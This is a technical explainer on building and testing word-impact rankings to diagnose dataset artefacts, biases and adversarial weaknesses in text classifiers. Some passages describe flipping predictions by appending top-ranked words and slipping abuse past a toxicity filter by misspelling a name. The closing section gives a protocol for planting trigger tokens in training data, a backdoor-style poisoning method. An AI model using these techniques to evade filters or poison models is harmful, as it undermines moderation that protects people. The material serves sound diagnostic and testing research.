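# Using global word-impact rankings to find dataset artefacts, learned biases and adversarial weaknesses in text classifiers

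## What a word-impact ranking is and which faults it can show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, or an online comment toxic or acceptable. Most classifiers learn the task from a training set, a collection of texts that people have already labelled. For a new text, the classifier computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. A word-impact ranking lists words by how strongly they move a classifier towards a given class across a whole collection of documents. Analysts use these rankings to find out what a classifier learned in training, including things nobody intended it to learn.

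Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, computed rankings for classifiers that separate spam from other Amazon reviews of toys and games. For one classifier, "great", "love" and "fun" ranked near the top for spam, and "small", "broke" and "disappointed" near the top for the other class. This is roughly what one would expect, since spam reviews promote products. For a different classifier trained on the same task, "Christmas" was among the ten strongest spam words, which is harder to explain. Spammers may post more before the holidays, or the people who built the dataset may have happened to sample a lot of December spam, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

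### The linear model, where the ranking comes for free

In the simplest kind of classifier, a logistic regression over word counts, the ranking is already sitting in the model. Training gives every word w in the vocabulary one number, its coefficient θ_w. If x_w is the number of times the word occurs in a text and p is the probability of the positive class, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … 

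where b is a constant. One more occurrence of a word adds θ_w to the left-hand side, the log-odds, whatever else the text contains. Sorting the vocabulary by coefficient therefore gives a ranking that holds for every document at once.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted such a model to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", which look like reasons to call a review positive, but also "animated" and "spielberg", which don't. Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, but a sentence that mentions him may still criticise the film. The negative words included "boring" and "failure", but also "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, which had a larger negative coefficient than "failure".

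Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. A spurious word is correlated with the label in the data but is not itself a reason to assign it. The distinction rests on human judgement and depends on the task. For example, "Spielberg" would be a genuine word for a classifier that sorts reviews by director.

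Ordinary testing tends to miss spurious words. Developers usually measure accuracy on a random part of the same collection, where Spielberg's films are as popular as in the training part, so the positive coefficient on his name improves accuracy. But if he makes a bad film, the classifier can mark angry reviews of it as positive.

A coefficient measures a change in log-odds, though it is also easy to misread as a change in probability. The same coefficient changes the probability by different amounts depending on the sentence's starting probability. Wang and Culotta, for example, chose film words whose coefficients passed a threshold of 1.0 in magnitude as their candidates. A coefficient of exactly 1.0 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 to only 0.98.

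### Local word scores

Neural networks, which now do most text classification, have no single coefficient per word, because a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, collected film-review sentences in which a usually reliable word pushed a network towards the wrong label. One positive review advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and erasing "skip" improved the network's prediction. A ranking for a network therefore has to start from local word scores, each of which measures how much one occurrence of a word contributed to the prediction for one document.

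There are several families of method for getting this number.

- Leaving the word out. Li and colleagues erase the word, run the classifier again and record how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changes.
- Fitting a simple local model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many copies of the document with random words missing and collects the classifier's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the coefficients of that model are the scores.
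- Dividing credit. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the words as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the prediction. Each word gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could join the text.
- Gradients. These measure how fast the output changes as one nudges the numbers that represent a word inside the network. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one.

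Another method, Anchor, looks for occurrences that keep the prediction the same while the rest of the document changes at random. The families of methods are more closely related than they appear. In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe gradients as the limit of ever smaller changes to the input. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, a word's SHAP score is its coefficient θ_w times the difference between its count in the document and its average count. For a rare word that occurs once, the score is nearly θ_w.

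Of the 15 practitioners interviewed in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had worked with SHAP-based methods, seven with LIME and six with gradients. Only four said that their methods met their goals.

Neural classifiers work on tokens rather than words, which complicates word rankings. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary and may be a whole word, a fragment or a punctuation mark, so a rare name like "Spielberg" might be split into two or three tokens. The scoring methods can give each token its own score, and these scores must then be converted into a single score for the word. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) uses the highest score among the word's tokens. Poché and colleagues make whole words the default in their library because fragments are hard to interpret.

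### From one prediction to a ranking

A local score explains one prediction, which can be enough to raise suspicion of a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. When they ran LIME on a single post, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. A single post can't show how widespread the problem is, so they checked the training set. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new, evenly split collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, only slightly better than chance.

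If they had picked a post without those header words, the explanation might have looked fine. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, features that matter across the collection may not matter in a particular document, and vice versa. A reader can go through explanations one by one until a pattern emerges, but this is slow, and the result depends on which documents the reader opens.

The alternative is to compute local scores over the whole collection, then combine the scores of all of a word's occurrences into one global score for each class (the aggregation) and sort the words by that score. Even a fairly plain average gives readable lists. Rönnqvist and colleagues trained classifiers to sort web texts into eight registers, such as how-to guides, opinion and narrative, and averaged the word scores over correctly classified texts. The how-to list began with "how" and "recipe", which seems right.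 The narrative list began with "newswire", "reddit" and "afp", the last presumably from the news agency Agence France-Presse. These three words relate more to a text's source than to storytelling, so an analyst would want to know how well the classifier works on narratives from other sources.

The resulting list describes one trained model, which may differ from another model trained on the same texts. Li and colleagues computed word importance for three networks trained on the same film reviews. "Masterpiece" came first for two of them. For the third, an older and less accurate design, "pathetic" came first and "masterpiece" tenth. (Their score measures the effect on the correct label, whichever label that is, so "masterpiece" and "dreadful" share a list. A ranking per class would separate them.)

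### Three faults, in three different places

An odd word near the top of a word-impact ranking may point to a dataset artefact, a learned bias or an adversarial weakness. People often confuse these faults, partly because one word can be involved in all three. But they occur in different places, and an analyst needs different evidence for each.

A dataset artefact is a link between a surface feature and a label that comes from how the data were collected or labelled. It exists in the data whether or not a classifier is trained on them. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training sets, negation words such as "not" and "never" are associated with the label "contradiction". *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in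 Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites 57.7% accuracy on one such dataset, SNLI, for models that see only the hypothesis. Without the premise, a model should do little better than guessing among the three labels, which would be right about a third of the time.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an artefact more broadly, as any feature whose presence changes the probability of a label. That seems too broad for reading a ranking, since it includes "masterpiece" as well as "spielberg". Requiring the link between word and label to come from how the data were collected or labelled excludes "masterpiece".

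Their experiments do show why the data and the model need separate checks. They tested whether two widely used neural classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on ten surface patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, another inference dataset. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The only pattern that neither used was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high with this pattern as without it (an odds ratio of 10.01). Since a word-impact ranking comes from the model's behaviour, an artefact that the model doesn't use shouldn't appear in the ranking, even if it is strong in the data. A ranking that shows no artefacts is therefore weak evidence that the dataset has none.

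A learned bias is a systematic shift in the classifier's output when a text mentions a group or topic, whatever the text says about it. Wang and Culotta give the example of toxicity detection, where the names of ethnic groups may correlate with the toxic label because members of those groups are often harassed. A classifier that learns this correlation may then flag harmless comments about those groups.

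An adversarial weakness is a small change of wording that flips the prediction but not the correct label. The word involved need not name a group or a topic. Word scores can help find such changes. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) applied Integrated Gradients to question-answering systems and found that altering high-scoring words in a question changed the response. It then built attacks from questions in which words like "a" and "the" had high scores or content words had low ones. Mor and colleagues built attacks directly from the ranking by writing short sentences around top-ranked words and appending them to documents of the opposite class.

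### One word, three faults

Suppose a forum wants to build a toxicity classifier. Its staff collect 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. To find enough toxic ones, they draw heavily on a single thread in which users abused migrants from the island of Velmora. (The island and all the numbers are invented.) The word "Velmoran" appears in 200 comments, 180 of which are labelled toxic. The labels are correct, because those comments are abusive. But 90% of the comments containing the word are toxic, compared with 50% of the whole collection, because of where the staff looked for toxic comments. This association is a dataset artefact, which can be found by counting how often the word appears with each label.

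The staff now train a classifier, and "Velmoran" comes third in the ranking for the toxic class. They write 500 harmless sentences, such as "My Velmoran neighbour grows tomatoes", and a second version of each with another nationality. The average probability of "toxic" is 0.35 for the first set and 0.10 for the second. That gap is a learned bias, even if no sentence crosses 0.5 and every prediction is correct.

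Finally, they add the sentence "I was reading a Velmoran cookbook" to a harmless complaint about a late bus. The classifier's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the forum hides the comment. This is an adversarial weakness, and it also works in the other direction, which is probably more useful to an attacker. Someone who writes abuse about Velmorans may stay below the threshold by misspelling the name.

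An artefact, a learned bias and an adversarial weakness could each occur without the others. The classifier might ignore the word, as BERT and RoBERTa ignored the pattern with the odds ratio of ten, which would leave only an artefact. The staff might remove the thread and still find the gap between the two sets of sentences if the network had learned it from the much larger body of text used in pretraining, which would be a bias without an artefact. And the word might change the classification of a few borderline comments in certain phrasings while barely moving the average over 500 sentences, which would be a weakness without a systematic bias.

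Ranking third does not prove any of this about a word. A word can rank high because it is good evidence for the label, or because the local scores are noisy and the aggregation formula has amplified the noise. Nor is it safe to assume that an odd-looking word is spurious, or that it is genuine. When Wang and Culotta had annotators label strongly weighted words by hand, the annotators marked 90 of 264 words from film reviews as spurious, about a third, and 119 of 219 from Kindle book reviews, more than half.

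The analyst therefore computes the ranking first, then tests whether it reflects what the classifier does, and then sorts the top words into genuine and spurious. For each spurious word, she searches the data for an artefact and the classifier's outputs for a bias or a weakness. The repair depends on what she finds, and she must check it on the kind of text where the old classifier went wrong.

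## Computing the ranking

With a linear model, an analyst only has to sort the coefficients. With a neural network she has to build the ranking herself, usually in five steps:

1. Choose a collection of documents and run the classifier on all of them.
2. Give every word occurrence a local score.
3. For each class, combine the scores of a word's occurrences into one number.
4. Filter out words that seem uninformative or too rare.
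5. Sort the remaining words and list the top k for each class, where k is often 10 or 20.

Choices at each step can move a suspicious word up the list or remove it. The method of Mor and colleagues is a useful worked example because its local score is either yes or no, so readers can follow the aggregation by counting.

### Anchors as local scores

The local score comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which looks for small sets of words that are enough to keep a prediction from changing. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together form an anchor for the positive class. As long as both stay, the prediction remains positive with a probability of at least τ when the other words change. The paper sets τ to 0.95.

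Mor and colleagues apply this condition to one occurrence at a time. Let d be a document, f(d) the class that the classifier predicts for it, and x a randomly altered copy of d. The word w at position i is an anchor if

Pr[ f(x) = f(d), given that w is still at position i of x ] ≥ τ

This makes counting easy, but it can miss a word that affects the prediction only in combination with others. In "not bad", perhaps neither word alone is enough to maintain the prediction.

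The result also depends on how one alters the copies, and published versions differ. The 2018 paper describes replacing words with others of the same part of speech, preferably ones with similar meanings. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, point out that the released code doesn't offer this. By default, it replaces each word outside the anchor with an unknown-word placeholder with 50% probability. Most of the resulting copies aren't sentences, and a classifier may react oddly to them. Mor and colleagues blank out words and let DistilBERT, a small language model, fill the gaps from its 500 most likely suggestions. This gives more natural text but requires running a second network.

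Some evidence suggests that anchors find the words a classifier relies on. Lopardo and colleagues studied an idealised version of the original method. This version checks every possible set of words, selects the shortest that meets the threshold and breaks ties by the higher probability. They proved that it leaves out words the classifier ignores and that, for linear classifiers, it selects the words with the largest positive coefficients after extra weight is given to words that are rare in the collection.

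Testing each occurrence separately gives up that second guarantee. The condition checks whether the prediction survives when the word is kept, but not whether it would change if the word were removed. Suppose a customer's message contains "refund" five times, and the classifier predicts "complaint" whenever it sees the word at least once. The coin-flip method removes all five occurrences in only 1 copy out of 32. If the program holds "the" in place instead, the prediction still survives in about 97% of copies, so "the" counts as an anchor too. These false anchors should mostly be common words, because common words have the most occurrences to test, and the aggregation has to account for them.

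### Choosing the documents

Mor and colleagues rank words for a class using the documents that the classifier assigned to that class, whatever their true labels. The ranking therefore reflects the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which makes it useful for finding faults.

Whether to use training or test documents is less clear. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova, 2025) classified what students said while solving a problem together. It scored only test data, because a model can overfit its training data, and words that matter only there would make the explanation misleading. Mor and colleagues also use the test set. However, the SHAP software package averages over the training data when it ranks features, according to *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021).

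For finding dataset artefacts, the choice of documents probably matters less than it seems. A test set from the same collection has the same artefacts, so a word like "Posting" in the newsgroup data would show up either way. The number of documents may matter more, since a word that never occurs in them can't enter the ranking, however strongly the classifier would react to it. In the invented forum example, "Velmoran" appears in 2% of comments, so a test set of 200 comments would include about four that contain it.

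### Four ways to combine the scores

For a word w and a class c, let A⁺(w,c) be the number of times w occurs as an anchor in documents assigned to c, and let A⁻(w,c) be the number of times it occurs in those documents without being an anchor. Mor and colleagues compare four formulas that turn these counts into a global score.

An invented example shows how much the formulas differ. A classifier separates complaints from other customer messages. In the messages it assigns to the complaint class there are 1,000 anchors and 19,000 other occurrences. Three of the words have these counts and scores:

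| Word | A⁺ | A⁻ | Square root | Share | Probabilistic score (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 960 | 6.32 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| refund | 30 | 10 | 5.48 | 0.75 | 0.060 |
| lavender | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The oldest formula is the square root of A⁺(w,c). It adapts a formula from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, which sums a word's absolute LIME scores over all documents and takes the square root. Taking the root doesn't change the order of the words, so the adapted formula ranks them by the number of times they are anchors. It puts "the" first, although 96% of the occurrences of "the" are not anchors.

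Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected to an assumption behind the sum, namely that a word has more influence if it occurs more often. In text this favours "the", "and" and "is", whose many tiny scores add up. They proposed dividing by the number of occurrences. With anchors this gives the share

A⁺(w,c) / (A⁺(w,c) + A⁻(w,c))

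Ranking by share puts "lavender" first. Any word that occurs only once and happens to be an anchor gets the maximum score of 1, and a large collection contains many words that occur only once. The average also relies on a word having a similar effect everywhere. A word that is decisive in one kind of document and irrelevant in another gets a middling score that is inaccurate for both.

Their second proposal keeps the square root but reduces it for words that are anchors for several classes. First one computes how a word's importance is spread over the classes:

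h(w,c) = √A⁺(w,c) / Σ_c′ √A⁺(w,c′)

The Shannon entropy of this distribution, H_w = −Σ_c h(w,c) log h(w,c), is zero if all of the word's anchors belong to one class and largest if they are spread evenly. The score is then

(1 − (H_w − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · √A⁺(w,c)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. Suppose "the" is also an anchor 40 times in the messages that aren't complaints, while "refund" and "lavender" never are. The entropy of "the" is then at its maximum for two classes, its weight drops to zero, and "refund" leads with 5.48. But if "the" had no anchors in the other class, it would keep its 6.32 and stay on top. Mor and colleagues found that most words are anchors for at most one class to begin with, so with anchors the correction does little.

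The better of the two proposals may depend on the number of classes. Van der Linden and colleagues compared them on LIME scores with a deletion test, which removes top-ranked words and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The average did slightly better on a two-class sentiment task, and the entropy version did better on newsgroup posts with twenty classes. They suggest that with two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so every explanation is informative about both. With twenty classes, low scores in unrelated documents reduce the average of a word that matters a lot for one class.

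### The probabilistic score

Mor and colleagues' own formula assumes that some anchors are mistakes. It treats the word at each position in a document as a random draw. At a non-anchor position, the word comes from a distribution p, in which common words are likely. At an anchor position, the word comes from a different distribution q with probability α; otherwise the anchor is an error and the word comes from p. A high q(w,c) thus means that w is typical of true anchors for class c, and they rank words by this value.

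One can't observe q directly, but it follows from the counts. Let a be the word's share of all anchors in the class, and n its share of all non-anchors:

a = A⁺(w,c) / Σ_w′ A⁺(w′,c)  and  n = A⁻(w,c) / Σ_w′ A⁻(w′,c)

The non-anchors come only from p, so n estimates p. The anchors are a mixture of the two distributions, so a should be about αq + (1 − α)p. Solving for q gives

q̃(w,c) = a/α − (1/α − 1) · n

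which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate under their model. With α = 0.5, the value in their experiments, it simplifies to 2a − n. For "refund" this is 2 × 0.030 − 0.0005, or about 0.060. For "the" it is 2 × 0.040 − 0.0505, or about 0.030, and for "lavender" it is 0.002. (The estimate can be negative for some words. Mor and colleagues smooth the values to turn them into probabilities, which doesn't affect the order.)

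So "refund" comes first, as it should. But "the" still comes second, even though it makes up a smaller share of the anchors (4%) than of the non-anchors (5%). If α is 1, nothing is subtracted and the order is the same as for the square root. In this example, "refund" ranks first for any α below 0.8, and "the" falls below "lavender" only when α is under about 0.23. The analyst has to pick α without knowing how many anchors are really errors, so it would be sensible to try a few values and see which words change rank.

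### What the formulas do to real lists

The invented example is not far from what happened with the Amazon reviews of toys and games. These are Mor and colleagues' top ten words for the non-spam class, before removing any common words:

| Formula | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small |
| Share | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health |
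| Probabilistic score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price |

The share produces a useless list of rare words. "Lavender" is a real example, from the corresponding list for spam reviews of home and kitchen products. The other two lists have six words in common, and the probabilistic score mainly replaces "the", "to", "this" and "was" with words like "waste" and "price". In deletion tests, the square root, the entropy version and the probabilistic score performed about equally well. Mor and colleagues prefer the probabilistic score because they find its lists more useful to read.

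That preference is reasonable, but readable lists can leave out evidence. In a ranking for positive tweets about the coronavirus, the square-root formula placed "co" and "corona" among the top fifteen words, while the probabilistic score moved both below 750th place. Dropping "corona" makes sense, since nearly every tweet in the collection is about it. But "co" is presumably left over from shortened web links, and an analyst looking for artefacts would want to check a link remnant that often keeps a prediction from changing. Once the anchors have been computed, sorting by both formulas takes almost no extra work, so the analyst might as well read both lists.

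### Averaging SHAP scores

Many analysts start from SHAP scores instead. These have a sign as well as a size, so analysts must decide how to handle the sign before averaging.

The SHAP package takes absolute values before averaging, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. Averaging the signed scores keeps the direction, but opposite effects cancel. A word that scores +0.8 in half of its occurrences and −0.8 in the other half, as "not" might, averages zero and drops out of the ranking. Anchors have no sign because they always support the predicted class.

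Wong and colleagues averaged the signed scores and then sorted the words by absolute score. For the class "regulating scripting", which covers how students manage the instructions for their task, 18 of the top 20 words had negative scores, meaning they were evidence against the class. These included the two strongest words, "hypothesis" and "derive". The only two positive words were "02" and "ten". Without the signs, a reader would mistake most of the list for evidence in favour of the class.

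Printing the scores also helps, because a top-20 list has twenty entries even when none of them matters much. The highest-scoring word for the students' negative emotional state was "huh" at 0.78, while the highest for the positive state was "hate" at −0.07. The test set contained only eight utterances of the positive class, so an analyst shouldn't rely much on the order of the positive list.

The ranking also depends on the denominator used to average a word's impact. Suppose one word adds 2.0 to the score in each of 10 documents out of 10,000, and another adds 0.05 in each of 6,000. Averaged over occurrences, the first word is 40 times as important as the second. Averaged over all documents, counting zero where a word is absent, the first scores 0.002 and the second 0.030, so the second is 15 times as important. Averaging over occurrences can therefore overrate rare words, as the share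 does, while averaging over all documents can overrate common ones, as the square root does.

Okeson and colleagues studied this problem in tabular data about people, not in text. All ten developers they interviewed used rankings by mean absolute score, and some already knew that these can miss a rare feature with a large effect. In a model that predicted income from census data, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, the difference between a feature's highest and lowest score. The range is sensitive to a single extreme value, so the researchers also tried a "typical range" between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In text, if absent words count as zero, a word that occurs in fewer than 5% of documents has a typical range of exactly zero, so the analyst would have to compute the percentiles over only the word's occurrences.

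They also measure how often a feature is among the three most important ones for a single prediction. This measure is easier to apply to words, and it avoids comparing the size of scores between documents. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt that LIME scores can be compared between documents, because a score's size depends on how many words the explanation contains and on the probability it has to account for. As a compromise, *NormLime* (2019) averages absolute LIME scores but gives more weight to those that are large relative to the other scores in the same explanation.

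Such a ranking can use features other than words. In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied SHAP to eight style markers, such as repetition, to explain a detector of machine-written peer reviews.

### Joining word pieces

Wong and colleagues didn't join the tokens of split words before aggregating, so "wal" and "ao" appear as separate entries in their lists. Both come from "walao", a Singaporean expression of surprise. In the list for the neutral state, they rank 14th and 20th, with scores of −0.25 and −0.18. If the two pieces always occurred together, the joined word would score −0.43 and rank eighth.

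Adding the scores of a word's pieces is natural for SHAP, whose scores are meant to sum to the prediction. Rönnqvist and colleagues instead take the highest score among the pieces, which can understate a word whose effect is spread over several. The risk is greatest for names and dialect words, because tokenizers often split them, and these words are also likely to reveal a learned bias.

A related choice is whether to merge forms of the same word. "Love", "loves" and "loved" take up three of the top ten places for toy spam in Mor and colleagues' ranking. Merging them would make room for other words, but the forms can affect the classifier differently, so it seems safer to merge them when reading the list than when computing it.

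### Filters

Mor and colleagues remove words that occur fewer than five times and stop words, a standard list of very common words, such as "the" and "of", which they regard as uninformative. Both filters make the list easier to read and faster to compute, with little loss of quality by the paper's measure. But they can also remove words that would reveal faults in the dataset or classifier.

Standard stop-word lists often include "not". In the toy reviews, "not" and "but" were the two strongest words for the non-spam class, and after filtering the ranking began with "small" and "broke". Losing "not" may be harmless there, because complaints naturally contain negations, but it would be serious in natural language inference, where negation words are a known artefact. Some stop-word lists also contain "nobody", so filtering could remove that too.

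The minimum count removes "lavender", but it would also remove "Velmorans", which appears in four comments in the small test set. Lowering the threshold isn't enough to make such a word rank high, because the probabilistic score is low for rare words anyway. In the example with 1,000 anchors, a word with five anchors and no other occurrences scores 0.010, a third of the score of "the". An analyst who has particular names or groups in mind should look up their scores directly instead of relying on them to appear in the top 20.

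Mor and colleagues filter words before scoring them, partly to save time, so a filtered word never gets a score and nobody can recover it afterwards. An analyst with enough computing power could instead score every word, keep the full table and apply the filters only to what she displays.

### Cost

Anchors take a lot of computation because the program can't calculate the probability in the anchor condition and has to estimate it. It generates altered copies and runs the classifier on each until it can place the true value above or below τ with enough confidence. A collection of 10,000 documents with 40 words each has 400,000 word occurrences. If each occurrence needed 100 copies, the program would have to run the classifier 40 million times, as well as fill the gaps in the copies.

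Mor and colleagues report that the released code took almost two days on 10,000 documents. An optimised version still took more than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Their own methods then made the computation up to 30 times faster.

The program keeps a running top-k list and stops early on any word that couldn't reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences turned out to be anchors. This alone cut the running time by 30% to 40%. Using less precise local scores also saves time. Reducing the language model's suggestions from 500 to 50 did no harm and sometimes improved the result. Accepting less certainty about each anchor mostly helped as well, presumably because errors in single occurrences average out over a collection.

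One shortcut lowers the threshold τ to as little as 0.55 for words that have often been anchors so far. It reduced quality more than any other single shortcut, which isn't surprising, since a word that does well early on faces an easier test later.

The fast versions generally kept around 80% of the top terms, so about four words in a list of 20 changed. Mor and colleagues note that the replacements can be just as influential, but an analyst is often looking for one odd word, which could be among the four that were dropped. A fast run is probably fine for a first look, followed by a slower run before the analyst concludes that a word is absent.

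Mor and colleagues used only documents of up to 200 characters, because single words have less influence in longer texts and the anchors became fewer and less meaningful. Running time also grew in proportion to the length limit. Their rankings therefore describe how the classifiers treat short reviews and tweets. A ranking computed this way could miss an artefact in longer documents, such as the header lines of newsgroup posts.

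Other scores take much less computation. One is the fraction of documents containing a word that the classifier assigns to the class. It needs only one run per document, and Mor and colleagues use it as a baseline, which their probabilistic score beat. But it can't separate a word's effect from that of the words that appear with it. If "Tuesday" mostly appears in messages that also contain "refund", it will look like a complaint word even if the classifier ignores it. Some analysts instead use attention weights, which certain networks compute anyway.

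The analyst can also give the classifier each vocabulary word alone, as if it were a complete document, and record the output as the word's WordsWorth score. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this takes 20,000 runs instead of 40 million. Words can be scored even if they never occur in the test set, which helps with rare names. For a linear model over word counts, the scores rank words in exactly the same order as the coefficients. For a neural network, the method removes all context, so it can't show that "skip" is harmless in "skip work to see it", and the network may behave strangely on one-word documents if it wasn't trained on any. The method is most useful for making a shortlist of words, whose real occurrences the analyst can then score with a slower method.

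## Testing whether the ranking can be trusted

A ranking may misdescribe the classifier, or the analyst may misread an accurate ranking. Researchers call word scores faithful if they reflect what the model does, and plausible if they match what people expect. Scores can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, "great", "love" and "fun" are plausible words for spam reviews of toys, but a program that only counted words in spam reviews, without running the classifier, would probably list them too. To judge faithfulness, the analyst therefore has to change something and see whether the classifier reacts as the ranking predicts, rather than just read the list.

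Rankings need testing because scoring methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common methods on the same film-review sentence and BERT classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated film-makers' names with a label could have found evidence for or against this, depending on which method she used.

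### Deleting the top words

In their deletion test, Mor and colleagues remove a fixed list of k words, w₁ to w_k, from the documents in ranked order. Let S[c] be the documents that the classifier assigns to class c, f̂(d,c) the probability it gives to c for document d, and dⁱ the same document without any occurrence of the first i words. Then

score = 1/(k + 1) · average over d in S[c] of Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [ f̂(d,c) − f̂(dⁱ,c) ]

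For example, the probability for a document might be 0.90 with all its words, 0.70 without the top word in a two-word list, and 0.50 without either word. Both drops are measured from the original 0.90, so the score is (0.20 + 0.40)/3 = 0.20. If deleting the first word had lowered the probability to 0.60 and deleting the second had lowered it to 0.50, the score would be (0.30 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.23. A list therefore scores higher if its strongest words come first.

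An earlier version by van der Linden and colleagues removes each document's own k highest-ranked words. With a fixed list, a document that contains none of the listed words adds nothing to the score. A fixed list suits an analyst who wants to know about a particular set of 20 words, but it makes the score depend heavily on how common those words are. For example, a word that lowers the probability by 0.01 in every document contributes as much on average as one that lowers it by 0.20 in 5% of documents.

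That may be why this test barely distinguished the probabilistic, square-root and entropy scores. Mor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture how much more useful they found the probabilistic list. The share's list of rare words scored worse than the other three, as expected, since removing "narrower" leaves nearly every document unchanged. So the test seems better at rejecting a bad list than at choosing between reasonable ones. It also doesn't show whether a word is genuine or spurious, since deleting either "masterpiece" or "spielberg" can lower the probability of a positive review.

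A score of 0.20 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Mor and colleagues included a reversed ranking as a sanity check and repeated the runs with five random seeds. An analyst could also delete random words that are about as common as the listed ones. If the probability falls just as far, the listed words affect the classifier little more than other words of similar frequency.

### What classifiers do with damaged text

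Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that missing words make a text abnormal, which undermines many deletion tests. In one of their examples, a classifier rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. They replaced its words with a placeholder, starting with those that Integrated Gradients scored highest. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%, but further masking raised it again, to 94.8% when only "words" was left. The word "words" is unlikely to be strong evidence of a good film. The classifier had probably never seen anything like this input, so its output was more or less arbitrary.

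Crothers and colleagues masked words in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity until the classifier's prediction changed. BERT and RoBERTa had similar F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7), but RoBERTa's prediction never changed in 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Over 90% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and removing words from a non-toxic comment shouldn't make it toxic, so RoBERTa's resistance to masking may well be desirable. For the same reason, a ranking for the "acceptable" class may get a low deletion score even if it is right.

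They also measured how far masking moved the texts from the training data in the network's internal representation. Masking two important tokens took film-review sentences, which averaged about 12 tokens, far outside the training data. Longer comments moved less per masked word but needed many more masked words before the prediction changed.

Crothers and colleagues therefore advise against using such scores to compare models, though they still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model, as Mor and colleagues do when they compare formulas. Even in that kind of comparison, damage to the text may distort the result. Removing the common words on the square-root list leaves a short toy review barely English, so part of that list's good score might come from the damage.

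*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked text during training. An analyst who trains her own classifier could meet this condition by masking random words in some of the training texts. With someone else's classifier, she could replace the top-ranked words with ordinary ones instead of deleting them, which at least keeps the sentences whole.

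### Planting a word

The deletion test has no known right answer to compare the scores with. Bastings and colleagues create one with a planted shortcut, a meaningless word that they deliberately tie to a label in the training data. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. The simplest is a single made-up token that determines the label. In a "token in context" shortcut, the token counts only if another special token is also present. In an "ordered pair", the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.
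2. Plant it. Copy some texts from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says. In their experiments, this made the dataset 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Confirm that the shortcut works. On the planted test set, the classifier trained on mixed data should be right nearly every time, and the one trained on original data should do no better than chance.
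5. Score the words of each test text with every method under comparison.
6. Check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step makes the answer known. The classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the planted test texts right, while those trained on original data got 50%. Nothing else in the texts could have indicated the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

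For the last step, Bastings and colleagues use two measures. Precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens, is the fraction of them that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over all texts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all of them. If the two tokens of an ordered pair rank 1st and 13th in a text, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 13. The precision shows only that one token is outside the top two, while the rank shows how far down it is.

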